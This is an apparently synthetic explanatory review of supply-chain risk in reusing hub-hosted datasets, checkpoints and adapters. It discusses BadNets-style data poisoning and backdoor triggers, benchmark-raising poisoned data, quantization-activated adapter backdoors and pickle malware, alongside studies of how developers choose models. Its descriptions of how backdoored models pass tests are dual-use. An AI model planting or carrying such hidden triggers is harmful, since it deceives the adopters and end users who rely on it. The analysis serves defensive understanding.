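# Benchmark gains as a reason to adopt unverified datasets, model checkpoints and adapters

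## Training artifacts and what their users can check

Developers seldom make every part of an AI model themselves. They build with training artifacts made by others, which include datasets, already trained models, and small add-on files that adapt those models to a task. They usually download these from a model hub, a public site where anyone can upload and download artifacts. The largest is Hugging Face, where Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg (2025), in *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem*, counted 1.86 million models. The publisher who releases an artifact and the adopter who builds with it often don't know each other.

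Suppose a small company wants a language model to sort incoming support emails by urgency. Its developer tests the open model the company uses on 500 emails that staff have already labelled, and it gets 390 (78%) right. On the hub, the developer finds an add-on file for that exact model, from an account with no real name and no other uploads. With the file attached, the score rises to 83%. The page has no information about the training data or how the training went. The developer has to decide whether to ship it knowing little beyond the five-point gain.

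Those five points are a benchmark gain. A benchmark is a fixed set of test items with an agreed way of marking the answers, and Wu, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Benchmarks and BenchDoor Attacks*, define the gain as a difference between two scores on it:

gain = Score(model after training, benchmark) − Score(base model, benchmark)

The size of the gain depends on the baseline. If the developer could have reached 82% by writing clearer instructions for the original model, the stranger's file adds only one point.

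### How each kind of artifact enters a product

A dataset is a collection of examples, such as emails labeled with the correct urgency. A product's model can be trained on a dataset, but the examples aren't visible in the finished model because it retains only their effect. A checkpoint is a file containing the weights of a whole model, the learned numbers that turn an input into an output. An adopter can run a checkpoint as it is or fine-tune it, which means training it further on new data.

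Fine-tuning every weight of a large model takes a lot of computing power, so many developers instead train an adapter, the kind of file the developer found. *LoRA* (2021) introduced the usual method, low-rank adaptation, which freezes the model's weights and learns a small correction to them. For a grid of weights W with 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, the method learns two thin grids, B with 8 columns and A with 8 rows, and the model then computes with W + BA. B and A together contain 65,536 numbers, compared with 16.8 million in W. In an example from Hugging Face, the adapter takes up about 6 megabytes and the full model about 700.

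Attaching an adapter takes one line of code. According to Hugging Face's *Parameter-efficient fine-tuning*, the loading function reads the base model's name from a configuration file in the adapter's repository, fetches that model and attaches the adapter to it. A user who specifies only the adapter's name therefore lets its publisher choose the base model too.

Other artifacts derive from existing checkpoints. A quantized copy stores the weights at lower precision so that the model runs on cheaper hardware, and Hugging Face suggests that publishers put such copies in separate repositories. A merged model blends the weights of several checkpoints, for instance by averaging them, without new training. A distilled model is a smaller model trained to imitate the outputs of a larger one. Cesarano and Monperrus (2026), in *The Grand Software Supply Chain of AI Systems*, point out that a merged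 model inherits from all its sources, and that a quantized copy can circulate under the original's name while computing different numbers. A test result therefore applies only to the exact combination that the adopter tested. *Hijacking a Trusted LLM in Real-World Quantized Deployments* (2026) describes an adapter that passes inspection at full precision and misbehaves only after the adopter quantizes the base model.

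### Why weights do not read like source code

If the publisher had sent an ordinary program, the developer could open it and search for a rule such as "if the email mentions this supplier, mark it as not urgent". Someone might have buried the rule in thousands of lines, but it would be written in a language that people read. An adapter that behaves the same way contains a long list of decimals, and the rule exists only in how they combine with each other and with the base model.

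Cesarano and Monperrus distinguish symbolic artifacts, such as scripts and configuration files, from trained artifacts, because a reader can infer behaviour from the contents of only the symbolic ones. The survey *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* (2026) makes the same point about adapters. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (2022) proves that, under standard cryptographic assumptions, a malicious trainer can hide behaviour that nobody can detect, even with access to the weights and training data. The proof covers a particular family of learning algorithms, not today's language models. It rules out a general guarantee from inspection but does not establish how well inspection works on any given adapter.

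Programmers can also check a program by compiling its source code again and comparing the result with the file they received, since a careful build process gives the same output every time. Adopters of a model cannot check it this way by retraining it. The order in which graphics chips schedule their work and round their sums varies from run to run, and the small differences compound over millions of steps, so two runs of the same procedure end in different weights even if nobody has tampered with either. A hash, a short fingerprint computed from a file, can still confirm that a download matches what the publisher uploaded, but as Cesarano and Monperrus note, it gives no information about the process that produced the file.

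Datasets are easier to check in one respect, because anyone can read the rows. But a dataset may have hundreds of thousands of rows, and a deliberately wrong label looks much like an honest mistake unless the reader already knows what to look for.

### What the hub page shows

An adapter's page typically has the files, a description called the model card, some scores and a download count. The publisher fills in the card, which can list the training datasets, base model and evaluation results. The hub turns those entries into links and search filters, as Hugging Face's *Model Cards* explains. A link to a well-known dataset looks official, but it comes from what the publisher typed. Hugging Face does not require a card. Laufer and colleagues found one for 67% of models, and half of the cards had fewer than about 240 words.

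Scores have a similar weakness because, as Hugging Face notes, the model's author often produces them. Under the newer system described in Hugging Face's *Evaluation Results*, an entry needs only a benchmark, a task and a number. Some entries have a "verified" badge, which means the evaluation ran on Hugging Face's computing service with a standard testing tool. The badge is good evidence that the model achieved the score, but it doesn't show whether the publisher trained on the test items or rewrites of them (contamination), or how the model handles inputs unlike those in the benchmark. The download count is even weaker evidence, because it counts requests for certain files, not people.

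The publisher supplies nearly everything an adopter can see about an artifact. The adopter cannot see the training data, the training process or the publisher's intentions, and so lacks the artifact's provenance, the record of who made it, from what data and by what process. A publisher can supply part of this record in an attestation, a signed statement that others can check, but Hugging Face warns in *Pickle Scanning* that a signature on an upload guarantees only where the file came from.

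The developer with the 500 emails has better evidence than most users. The five-point gain is probably real, because the developer ran the test personally and the publisher cannot have trained on the private emails.

### BadNets: passing the test and failing on chosen inputs

*BadNets* (Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg, 2017) describes a user who gets a model from an outside trainer, tests it privately on examples the trainer has never seen, and accepts it only if its accuracy reaches a target. The paper shows that a malicious trainer can meet the target and still decide what the model does on inputs the trainer chooses. This hidden behaviour is called a backdoor, and the input feature that activates it is called the trigger. Gu and colleagues planted backdoors mainly through data poisoning, which meant adding training examples that paired the trigger with a wrong label. The network learned this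 pairing along with its normal task.

The simplest experiment by Gu and colleagues used a network that reads handwritten digits with 99.5% accuracy. The trigger was a single bright pixel in a corner that is always dark in ordinary images. Gu and colleagues tried all 90 ways of turning one digit into another. On clean images, the backdoored networks' error rates were at most 0.17 percentage points higher than that of a network without the backdoor, and sometimes slightly lower. On images with the pixel, they output the attacker's chosen digit more than 99.9% of the time.

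The second experiment used photographs of American traffic signs. The trigger was a sticker about the size of a Post-it note, and the attacker wanted the model to mistake stop signs with the sticker for speed-limit signs.

| Network | Accuracy on clean signs | Stop signs with sticker read as speed limits |
|---|---|---|
| Honest | 90.0% | not applicable |
| Backdoored, yellow square | 89.3% | 90.3% |
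| Backdoored, picture of a bomb | 87.1% | 94.2% |
| Backdoored, picture of a flower | 90.2% | 93.7% |

The last column is the attack success rate, the share of triggered inputs on which the model produces the output the attacker chose. Wu and colleagues also measure the base model on the same inputs, since a model may tend to produce that output even without a backdoor. Gu and colleagues then stuck a real yellow Post-it on a stop sign near their office and photographed it. The network classified it as a speed-limit sign with 95% confidence.

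The third experiment matters most to anyone who downloads checkpoints. In it, an adopter takes the American network from a hub and retrains part of it on clean photographs of Swedish signs. The network retrained from the backdoored version scored 74.9% on clean Swedish signs, compared with 72.7% for the one retrained from the backdoor-free version. An adopter who compared these scores would have picked the compromised network. With the trigger present, its accuracy fell to 61.6%, compared with 70.2% for the other network.

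It would be a mistake to rely heavily on the 2.2-point difference, which Gu and colleagues were not trying to produce and which may be due to chance in training. The backdoor was also much weaker after retraining, and when they strengthened it, the advantage disappeared. At one setting, accuracy on triggered signs dropped to 45.1%, but accuracy on clean signs also dropped, to 68.3%, well below that of the network without a backdoor. It is safer to conclude only that a higher score on clean inputs did not rule out a backdoor.

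Suppose an adapter that sorts emails by urgency has a backdoor that makes it mark every email containing a certain supplier's name as not urgent. If none of the 500 test emails contains that name, the backdoor does not affect the score. Testing on another 5,000 ordinary emails would not help if the name is missing from those as well.

Gu and colleagues also examined the Caffe Model Zoo, where people obtained models at the time. Of its 39 entries, 22 had no hash. One popular model's hash did not match the download, probably because its author had forgotten to update it, and none of the 24 comments on the model's page mentioned the mismatch.

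### Malicious code in the file is a separate problem

A backdoor in the weights causes harm when the model runs and the trigger appears. An attacker can also put ordinary malicious code in the file that holds the weights. Pickle, a Python format long used for checkpoints, can store instructions as well as data, and loading a pickle file can execute them. This code can steal passwords, for example, before the model has processed any input, even if the weights contain no backdoor.

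Scanning is more effective here because there is code to find. Hugging Face's *Malware Scanning* describes a scan of every file in a repository. General antivirus software misses pickle attacks, so Hugging Face also extracts the list of outside functions that a pickle file calls for and highlights suspicious ones, though it cautions that this is not foolproof. A more thorough remedy is a format that does not store code, such as safetensors. The research group EleutherAI reported the outcome of a security review of safetensors in *Audit shows that safetensors is safe and ready to become the default*. Hugging Face's tools now save adapters in this format.

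None of this detects a backdoor in the weights. Safetensors stores a backdoored adapter the same way it stores any other, and a malware scan of the file will find nothing.

### Three claims about benchmark gains

The worry about using a stranger's adapter combines three claims that each need separate evidence: that benchmark gains cause adoption, that compromised artifacts can deliver gains, and that a gain should change how much an adopter trusts an artifact.

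Whether benchmark gains cause adoption depends on how developers behave. Gu and colleagues assumed a user who accepts any model above a target accuracy. Wu and colleagues argue that an attacker needs more than this, because an artifact that only preserves performance gives nobody a reason to adopt it, so they require their poisoned data to raise the score. Both assumptions are plausible. *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors* (2026) likewise describes users who often deploy adapters after no more than a quick sanity check. But these users may have chosen the adapter for its licence, or because a colleague uses it, rather than for its benchmark score.

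Researchers can test whether a compromised artifact can improve benchmark scores. It might not, because poisoned examples teach the model wrong answers. In the digit experiment, errors on clean images rose as the share of poisoned images grew. An attacker who wants people to adopt an artifact needs it to have both a higher benchmark score and a high attack success rate.

Even if both of those claims are true, they don't show that the developer should trust the adapter less because of its five-point gain. Honest publishers release adapters because they raise scores. The gain makes a backdoor more likely only if compromised adapters produce gains of that size more often than honest ones do.

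## What developers say about choosing models

Several research groups have asked developers how they choose the models they build with. Developers describe shortlisting models by popularity, publisher, colleagues' advice and cost, then comparing the shortlisted models, often on their own data. A gain in benchmark score can decide that final comparison, but by these accounts other factors usually determine which models make the shortlist.

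### Twelve interviews with Hugging Face users

Jiang, Synovic and colleagues (2023) give the most detailed account of how developers choose models in *An Empirical Study of Pre-Trained Model Reuse*. They started from Hugging Face's 18,348 listed users, 690 of whom had paid PRO accounts. They ranked PRO and regular users separately by number of models published and contacted the top 50 in each group. Twelve people agreed to an interview of 30 to 45 minutes. They report a response rate of 24%, but 12 out of 100 is 12%. Nine of the 12 interviewees had PRO accounts, and they had each published between 4 and 2,500 models. Most were engineers, seven worked for small organisations, and 11 worked with language models.

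Jiang and colleagues combined the answers into a process with four stages:

1. **Reusability assessment.** Developers work out what the task needs, including speed, size and licence, and whether to reuse a model at all. Three interviewees reused models because they lacked the computing power to train their own.
2. **Model selection.** They pick an architecture, which is the design of the network, and then a particular checkpoint with that design.
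3. **Downstream evaluation.** They download a few candidates, fine-tune them for the task, and test and compare the results.
4. **Deployment.** They put the model into a product, where its size, robustness and documentation can all cause trouble.

Developers may return to an earlier stage when a candidate disappoints.

In the second stage, most interviewees relied on popularity, which they saw as a sign of the community's "trust in the model". One said that a model with many downloads "could be a good start point to try". They also commonly chose models from large companies such as Google and Meta, believing these companies clean their data carefully. Four chose language models based on what the training data contained, for example whether it was in the right language.

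The hub's design may encourage developers to rely on popularity, because checking it takes one click and comparing performance takes much longer. Liu, Xing and colleagues (2025), in *PTMPicker*, describe how a developer searches the hub. The developer picks one of 44 task labels, sorts the results by trending status, downloads, likes or date, and then has to read model cards one at a time.

Scores matter more in the third stage. Two engineers, whom the paper calls P3 and P6, compared several models to get the best performance on their task. P7 would not use a "weird architecture" even if its documented performance was higher. Three others gave performance and architecture equal weight.

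P3 and P6 most closely resemble the user in the BadNets paper, and a backdoored checkpoint could win their comparison in the same way. A higher score was not enough for P7, who objected to an unfamiliar design rather than an unknown publisher. An adapter for a well-known base model would not raise that objection.

### Complaints about scores and missing records

Nine of the 12 interviewees said that a model's claimed performance often differs from its actual performance. Two of them had sometimes failed to reproduce a publisher's result after following the same steps with the same data, and even the same hardware. Ten complained of missing details. Only three raised security or privacy risks, and one of them worried about sending sensitive data to Hugging Face's servers, which is a different problem from a compromised model.

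These developers had good reason to run their own tests. When they do, an inflated score on a model card would only get a model shortlisted, which weakens one way a compromised artifact might spread. But the tests they describe measure task performance, so they would be far more likely to expose an exaggerated score than a backdoor.

Interviewees also wanted better provenance, though not mainly for safety. Four asked for more detail about datasets, and the reason given was that authors process data differently, which makes their results hard to compare. Two wanted training logs to see how the publisher had produced the model. Because Jiang and colleagues also counted a table of performance results as part of provenance, an interviewee who valued provenance may have wanted more scores. We therefore can't tell from the answers whether anyone would accept a lower score for a better record of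 how a model was made.

Jiang and colleagues copied 63,182 model repositories in August 2022 to see what an adopter could check. An organisation on Hugging Face can verify itself by showing that it controls a web domain, and 199 of 6,243 organisations (3.19%) had done so. Publishers can also sign a commit (a recorded change to a repository) with a cryptographic key that ties the change to the key's holder, but only 132 repositories (0.21%) had signed commits. The antivirus scanner ClamAV flagged no packages.

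That last result is weak evidence of safety, since malware scans miss backdoors. The verification figure counts organisations equally, regardless of how much people use their models, and the big companies that interviewees preferred may well have been among the 199. The figure better describes the many small publishers, where an adopter usually had no confirmation of who was behind an account. These numbers also come from an early stage of the hub, which has since grown about thirtyfold.

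### Advice, contracts and cost

In more recent studies, participants gave published scores even less weight. For *The Trust Paradox*, Sadeghi, Crisan and Lin (2026) interviewed eight computer science researchers, most of them doctoral students, about leaderboards, which publicly rank models by score or by users' votes. Seven said that they chose models mainly on the recommendation of peers. They trusted peers most, then independent evaluators, then the companies selling the models. Several waited for others to adopt a new model before trying it. Waiting is a sensible way to avoid disappointing models, but it protects against a hidden backdoor only if an early user looks for one.

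Sadeghi and colleagues conclude that all eight participants distrusted leaderboards but still used them as rough guides. Their counts support a weaker claim. Five of the eight knew little or nothing about leaderboards beforehand, and only three described using them to narrow a search. Scores mattered most to the three researchers in natural language processing, whose reviewers expect comparisons with the best existing models. Seven of the eight wanted leaderboards to show cost. The requests for provenance information came from the two researchers in systems and privacy.

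Companies have more formal procedures. *S3C2 Summit 2025-09* (Rahman, Acar and colleagues, 2026) summarises a September 2025 meeting of ten practitioners from eight companies, held under a rule that kept speakers anonymous. Participants found it hard to decide which third-party models to trust. Their teams often relied on agreements between companies and on internal checks. The decision also depended on where data would be stored, whether the model met the company's rules, and legal approval. The passage on choosing models does not mention benchmark scores, but the organisers had asked specifically about choosing safe and secure models, so we can conclude little from the omission.

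A company can't sign an agreement with an anonymous account, so a strict version of this procedure would rule out the adapter from the email example. But the procedure might never be applied to the adapter. Participants said that developers make most decisions about ordinary software components, and that security teams step in only after a scanning tool flags a concern. If adapters enter products the same way, a backdoored one could get through without review, because the usual tools have nothing to flag. Some participants wanted to treat models and datasets as part of the supply chain, with records of where training data came from, but they discussed this as a new idea, not an established practice.

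Signs of safety can also make people more comfortable loading a model. *On the (In)Security of Loading Machine Learning Models* (Digregorio, Di Gennaro and colleagues, 2025) reports a survey of 62 practitioners, 53 of whom had loaded or shared models. They were not told that the study was about security. Respondents rated their comfort with short pieces of code that load a shared model. When the code turned on "safe mode" in the machine-learning library Keras, average comfort rose from 4.5 to 7.8 out of 10, and the number worried about malicious code fell from 44 to 8. Of the 53 who had loaded or shared models, 39 (73.6%) said they would be more comfortable if hubs scanned uploaded files.

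Some of that comfort was misplaced, because Digregorio and colleagues had found ways to run malicious code with safe mode on. The survey shows that a reassuring label can shift stated trust considerably, at least among these 53 people. It did not test whether a high benchmark score has a similar effect.

### What developers report as security problems

Unlike interviews, posts on public forums show what developers raise without being asked. Nguyen, Le and Babar (2026), in *Securing the AI Supply Chain*, collected about 2.2 million discussions from Hugging Face and linked GitHub projects. They used keywords and a trained classifier to pick out 312,868 that seemed to concern security. They then read a sample of 753 and sorted the problems and proposed solutions by type. One post could contain several of each.

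| Area | Problems recorded | Solutions recorded |
|---|---|---|
| System and software | 945 | 369 |
| External tools and services | 339 | 289 |
| Models | 164 | 33 |
| Data | 77 | 6 |

Models and data account for about 16% of the problems and 6% of the solutions. The model problems cover harmful or runaway outputs and manipulated prompts, and none of their main groups concerns backdoors planted in downloaded weights. Nguyen and colleagues defined security broadly, though. Their largest group, with 325 entries, is incompatible software that crashes or becomes unstable.

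Compromised models may be more common than these counts suggest, because developers report only what they notice. A crash is hard to miss, but the effect of a backdoor may look like an ordinary error. If the email adapter marked one supplier's messages as not urgent, staff would probably think the model was inaccurate. The counts are better evidence of what developers focus on. Their security discussions are mostly about software, for which they also have most of their fixes.

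### How far to trust these answers

Interviews work well for finding out which considerations exist and in what order people say they apply them, but much less well for measuring how common each one is. Jiang and colleagues stopped recruiting because interviews after the seventh participant added no new themes. That is a reasonable stopping rule for compiling a list of themes, but nine out of 12 participants is still not an estimate for all users of the hub.

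The sample also leans towards active publishers. PRO users made up under 4% of the hub's listed users but 75% of the interviewees, and everyone interviewed had published at least four models. Publishers know how to fine-tune and test models, and people who only download them probably test less, so the interviews may overstate how much checking goes on. The researchers Sadeghi and colleagues interviewed are unrepresentative in a different way, because many of their examples concern famous models such as ChatGPT rather than strangers' uploads.

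Interviewees' answers also depend on what they are asked. Jiang and colleagues asked directly whether popularity, maintenance and quality were useful, so we can't tell how many interviewees would have mentioned popularity unprompted. Developers' stated reasons may also differ from their real ones. A developer who took the first model in the search results may remember comparing several, or may cite testing because it sounds more respectable than convenience.

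Later work has not filled these gaps. Jones, Jiang and colleagues (2024), in *What do we know about Hugging Face?*, reviewed 18 papers and found that two claims about model selection rested solely on the 12 interviews. One was that popularity matters more than maintenance and quality. The other was that selection depends on performance, along with architecture, reproducibility and portability. In data from the hub, they found only a weak link between a model's downloads and the number of models derived from it. They judged the claim about performance too imprecise to test. Four of the five authors had also worked on the interview study, so this was not an independent check.

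None of these studies asked people to weigh a score gain against unknown provenance. The closest evidence is a survey of 30 practitioners in *Reward-Free Code Alignment from Pretrained or Fine-Tuned LLM* (2026), a paper on training models to write better code. Fourteen (46.7%) preferred an option with larger relative improvements in security and compliance despite its lower absolute performance, which suggests that some developers will give up performance for other qualities. But the respondents were comparing measured properties of a model. An unknown publisher is a different kind of risk because the adopter has no measurement of it.

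A choice experiment could test this directly by showing developers pairs of adapters that differ in score gain, publisher and documentation, and asking which they would use. If a named publisher with full training records influenced their choices as much as four extra points of accuracy, provenance would be worth about four points to them. The developer in the email example would then turn down the stranger's five-point gain only if a documented adapter offered more than one point.

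Download counts and source code have the opposite weakness, because they record what developers chose without their reasons.

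## What download counts and source code show

Hugging Face hosted about 2.67 million public models on 28 February 2026, according to *Learning From the Best* (Wu, Yang and colleagues, 2026), a study of what popular models have in common. (This Wu is not the author of the BenchDoor paper.) More than a quarter of the models were under six months old. Most attract almost no interest. Wu and colleagues excluded the newest models and any smaller than 300 mebibytes, which left 967,002. Only 66,909 of those (7%) had two or more likes.

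Downloads are just as concentrated. Longpre, Akiki and colleagues (2025), in *Economies of Open Intelligence*, used Hugging Face's internal logs to study 2.2 billion downloads between June 2020 and August 2025. Only 2,875 models, about 0.15% of those on the hub, were ever among the 200 most downloaded in a week, and they accounted for 49.6% of all downloads. The concentration can be even greater within a single task. Kadasi, Kondam and colleagues (2025), in *Model Hubs and Beyond*, found 1,207 models that label text as positive, negative or neutral, and the top 100 received over 99.99% of the downloads.

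A compromised model therefore reaches almost nobody just by being on the hub. Its publisher needs it to become popular or a particular adopter to find it. A low download count is also weak grounds for suspicion. The email adapter, which came from an account with no other uploads, looks like most of what honest people publish.

Developers in interviews said they preferred models from large companies, but downloads have shifted away from them. Companies' share of downloads fell from 69% in the years up to 2022 to 37% in 2025, while the share of individual users rose from 17% to 39%. The shift is somewhat smaller than it looks, because many popular uploads are converted copies of a company's model. Three groups that specialise in such copies, lmstudio-community, comfy and mlx-community, received over 22% of recent downloads. Anyone who downloads one of their files has to trust both the company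 that trained the model and the group that converted it.

### Longer chains, thinner records

A model on the hub is often several generations removed from its original base model. Laufer and colleagues reconstructed these lineages from the base models that publishers declare. IBM's Granite 3.1, for instance, had 146 descendants across five generations. Eighteen were made directly from Granite 3.1, five by fine-tuning and 13 by quantization, and only two of the 18 had descendants of their own. Other lineages ran to nearly 40 generations. Someone adopting a model at the end of such a lineage would need to know what data and process went into every step.

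Documentation gets worse from parent model to child. On average, a parent's model card was about twice as long as its child's, and about 30% of derived models had cards containing a phrase such as "automatically generated". Laufer and colleagues also compared licences across 320,065 parent-child links and found a change in 15% of them. Most changes were from restrictive licences to permissive ones, sometimes in apparent conflict with the parent's terms. A child's page can therefore be incomplete, and it can also be wrong about what the model inherited. The trees also omit any parent that a publisher did not declare.

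Information about training data has become scarcer too. Up to 2022, 79.3% of downloads went to models whose publishers had disclosed their training data and made it available. By 2025, that share had fallen to 39%. These figures come from Longpre and colleagues, whose trained annotators examined the most downloaded models because the hub's metadata often lacks this information.

This drop could have happened without publishers becoming more secretive, because the percentages are weighted by downloads and so also depend on which kinds of models people use. In the early years, about three quarters of downloads were for small text encoders such as BERT, which turn text into numbers for searching or sorting. Users later moved to much larger models that generate text and images, and the makers of these models disclose less.

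Missing information about training data did not prevent mass adoption. Users did not necessarily give up disclosure for better performance, because for many tasks they may have had no comparable documented model to choose.

### Why a download is not a user

*The ATOM Report* (Lambert and Brand, 2026), a study of about 1,500 leading open language models, explains that Hugging Face's download counts include requests from programs. Many software projects run automatic tests whenever someone changes the code, and a test may fetch a small model each time. Longpre and colleagues give the example of vLLM, a program for running language models, whose tests repeatedly download OPT-125M, a model hardly anyone uses for anything else.

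The count can also be far too low. A company may download a model once, copy it to its own servers and use it to answer millions of customers. Other companies get the same model from a cloud provider or a different hub, and Hugging Face doesn't count those downloads.

Longpre and colleagues tried to correct for automatic downloads by counting at most one download per user per day. Models from before 2023 still had implausibly high totals, so for many comparisons the researchers counted only downloads within a year of a model's release. This limit removes a lot of automatic traffic, but it also removes downloads by people who have a good reason to use an older model.

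Model size also distorts download counts. Lambert and Brand note that a model with 1.5 billion parameters (weights) routinely gets 10 to 50 times as many downloads as one with 400 billion, because it is cheaper to run and turns up more often in automatic tests. They therefore compare a new model with others of similar size, the same length of time after release. If downloads depended only on benchmark scores, the large models would be ahead, since they generally perform better, but most people can't run them.

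Other measures of popularity give different rankings. OpenRouter, a service that runs models for its customers, records how much text each model processes. Two DeepSeek models accounted for as much as 75.6% of the open-model text there in June 2025, even though Alibaba's Qwen models have many times more downloads than DeepSeek's. Longpre and colleagues chose not to use OpenRouter's figures because its customers and its selection of models are unrepresentative. Downloads and likes, the two counts on a Hugging Face page, agree only moderately. Wu and colleagues found a correlation of 0.36 between them, where 1 means that both rank the models in the same order and 0 means that they are unrelated.

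A high download count might come from many satisfied users or from one test script that downloads the same files repeatedly. Part of a high count also comes from earlier downloads, since people can sort the hub by downloads and pick from the top.

### Whether better models get more downloads

In the most direct test, Kadasi and colleagues ran the 500 most downloaded sentiment models on tweets, Amazon reviews and sentences from financial news. They scored each model by F1, which ranges from 0 to 1 and penalises both missed and false labels. They also divided the test items into easy, ambiguous and hard.

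Models with more downloads did slightly better. On the easy items, the correlation between download rank and F1 was 0.27 for tweets, 0.26 for reviews and 0.20 for financial news. It was also 0.27 on 1,000 Reddit comments that the researchers had newly collected and labelled. A correlation of 0.27 means one ranking accounts for about 7% of the variation in the other.

Many adopters fine-tune a model before using it, so Kadasi and colleagues also fine-tuned each model on the three datasets and tested it again. Popularity was a poor guide to which model would then perform best. On easy and ambiguous items, the correlations between popularity and performance became slightly negative, between −0.07 and −0.15, and not all of them were distinguishable from zero. On hard items they were positive, at 0.15 and 0.21.

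The paper's most striking example is german-sentiment-bert, which ranked 12th by downloads and 266th by F1 on easy tweets. The tweets are in English, so the model may still have been a sensible choice for people who needed to classify German text. The same problem applies throughout the study, since a model built for another language or subject can score badly on these tests and still be the best option for its users. The link between downloads and performance on the adopter's own task could therefore be stronger than 0.27, but the study cannot measure it.

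Published scores can't explain much of these models' popularity, since about 60% of the 500 had none. Of the models with published scores, about 88% scored lower in tests by Kadasi and colleagues than on their own model cards. The researchers call this overstatement, but they usually didn't know which data the publisher had used, so the scores may differ only because the models do worse on unfamiliar text.

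Documentation was much more closely related to popularity. The correlation between download rank and the share of the model card that was fully completed was 0.62. But well-documented models performed only slightly better than the rest, with correlations of 0.15 to 0.23 where they were distinguishable from zero.

Wu and colleagues found a similar pattern across all kinds of models. They took the 66,909 models that passed their filters and measured 31 features of each one, such as the length of the card and the file format. They then compared the top 10% by downloads with the bottom 80%, and repeated the comparison for likes. For features that come in amounts, they used a statistic called Cliff's delta:

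δ = P(popular model has more) − P(unpopular model has more)

The probabilities refer to one popular and one unpopular model picked at random. By convention, a delta below 0.147 is negligible and one from 0.147 to 0.33 is small.

| Feature | δ by downloads | δ by likes |
|---|---|---|
| Words in the model card | 0.296 | 0.292 |
| Blocks of example code | 0.282 | 0.252 |
| Links to research papers | 0.268 | 0.249 |
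| Links to GitHub | 0.264 | 0.227 |
| Tables in the model card | 0.180 | 0.117 |

Card length differed most between popular and unpopular models. When models were grouped by downloads, the median card had 451 words in the popular group and 234 in the unpopular group. A delta of 0.296 means that if one model is picked at random from each group, the popular one has the longer card about 65% of the time, so the groups overlap a great deal. Tables had a small effect on downloads and a negligible one on likes.

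Machine-readable benchmark results, the entries that let the hub display a model's scores, did not have even a small effect on either measure. This counts against the idea that publishing a score is enough to attract users. It doesn't test whether a higher score attracts more of them, because the feature records only whether results are present. It also excludes results in ordinary tables in the model's card. Wu and colleagues did count tables, but those could contain anything.

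Wu and colleagues also trained a classifier to tell popular models from unpopular ones using the features together. Given one of each, it ranked the popular model higher about 86% of the time. Card length contributed most to its predictions, and model size came second when popularity was measured by downloads. Benchmark results were not among the ten most useful features. The classifier did much worse when they trained it on one kind of publisher, such as companies, and tested it on another, such as universities, which suggests that the features associated with popularity depend on the kind of publisher.

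The study's 300-mebibyte minimum excludes adapters of a few megabytes, such as the email adapter, so the results mostly describe checkpoints. People may choose adapters differently, for example by looking for anything that fits the model they already have.

Both studies are observational and warn against reading their results as evidence of cause. A long card might persuade people to download a model. A well-known laboratory might attract downloads through its name and also write long cards, or a publisher might improve the card after the model becomes popular. Neither study can separate these explanations or isolate the effect of a benchmark score. A leaderboard correction could help if fixing a scoring error changed the ranks of some models while the models themselves stayed the same. If their downloads then followed their new ranks, the scores themselves would be driving adoption.

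### How Chinese models took the lead

Lambert and Brand think performance contributed to the rise of Chinese open models. In December 2024, the best Chinese open model overtook the best American one on Arena, a site where people compare two models' answers without knowing which model wrote each. Chinese models overtook American ones in total downloads about eight months later. By March 2026, they had 1.15 billion downloads, compared with 723 million for American models. Lambert and Brand argue that a small lead in performance can produce a large lead in adoption, because users choose the best model by default.

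The order of events fits that argument better than the details do. DeepSeek V3 took the lead on Arena, but Qwen accounts for most downloads of Chinese models. Qwen had 942 million by early 2026, while DeepSeek had about 128 million in January. DeepSeek V3 is also in the largest size class, over 250 billion parameters, while about three quarters of the downloads that Lambert and Brand tracked were for models with fewer than 10 billion. People who need a model that runs on one ordinary graphics card are not choosing between DeepSeek V3 and its American rival, because models that large don't fit on one.

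Qwen's small models may well have been the best of their size, in which case performance could still explain their success. But Alibaba also released them in many sizes, which made it easier to find one that fitted. Figures for whole countries can't show which explanation is right. Comparing scores and downloads within each size class might, and Lambert and Brand have the download data for such a comparison.

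Much of the hub now builds on models from a single publisher, Qwen. Among new fine-tuned models and other adaptations whose declared base was one of the tracked models, Qwen's share rose from 1% in January 2024 to 69% in February 2026. A hidden flaw in a widely used Qwen checkpoint could pass to many models derived from it, including some whose users have never heard of Qwen.

### Flagged models in working code

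Source code can show that a developer wrote a particular model into a program, which downloads can't show. For *Vulnerable Models in the AI Supply Chain* (2026), Nguyen, Le and Babar, who did the forum study, searched public code on GitHub for models that a security scanner had flagged. They started with 16,977 models from a database run by Protect AI, a security company whose warnings Hugging Face displays.

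| Where the flagged models appeared | Flagged models | Extent |
|---|---|---|
| Code on GitHub | 3,757 (22.1%) | 21,313 places in 5,040 repositories |
| Repositories that produce software packages | 68 (0.4%) | 185 packages |
| Base models for fine-tuning | 136 (0.8%) | 419 derived models |
| Apps hosted on Hugging Face | 657 (3.9%) | 1,239 apps |

"Flagged" often doesn't mean "malicious", and these numbers are alarming only if it does. Many warnings concern pickle files, and an honest publisher can trigger one by saving a model in that format. The labels also come from automatic scans. Nguyen and colleagues switch between calling the models "vulnerable" and "malicious".

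The two most common models in the results were a tiny model that Hugging Face made for software tests, which appeared 976 times, and a sentiment classifier with over 655,000 downloads, which appeared 594 times in 449 repositories. The classifier was flagged because of its pickle file. An attacker who controlled that file could do serious harm, but the flag isn't evidence that an attacker controls it.

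We can also learn little from the flags about backdoors in weights. Protect AI's "backdoor" category covers hidden changes to a model's architecture rather than to its weights. Nguyen and colleagues note that the scanner does not cover data poisoning, so a model like those in the BadNets experiments would probably not be in the database.

The study's most useful evidence shows how developers load these models. Nguyen and colleagues analyzed 1,156 Python files from 817 repositories, excluding test code. They replaced each flagged model's name with a marker, traced where the program sent it, and used an algorithm to find patterns that recurred across files. After removing duplicates, they had 195 patterns. In some, the program passes the name straight to a loading function. In others, it stores the name in a variable first, passes it through another function, or loads the model only under some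 condition.

None of the patterns included a check on where the model came from or whether its file had changed. The conditions were for practical tasks, such as choosing between two models or looking for a copy already on the computer. Nguyen and colleagues also examined 554 places where a program loaded a flagged model, and the warning applied to the loading method in 553 of them. Of these, 533 involved files that could run code when loaded. The developer had left out or turned off an available protection in 261 of the 533, and the loading function had no such protection in the other 272.

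So the tools are partly to blame. Hugging Face's library for loading datasets, for example, doesn't compare downloaded files with their expected hashes unless the developer turns this check on. Developers who copy the standard example will usually go without it.

Nguyen and colleagues acknowledge that some validation may have happened even where the algorithm found no checks. The algorithm looked for common patterns, so it could miss a careful developer's unusual check. A company might also inspect a model before anyone writes its name into the code, and that inspection would leave no trace in the code.

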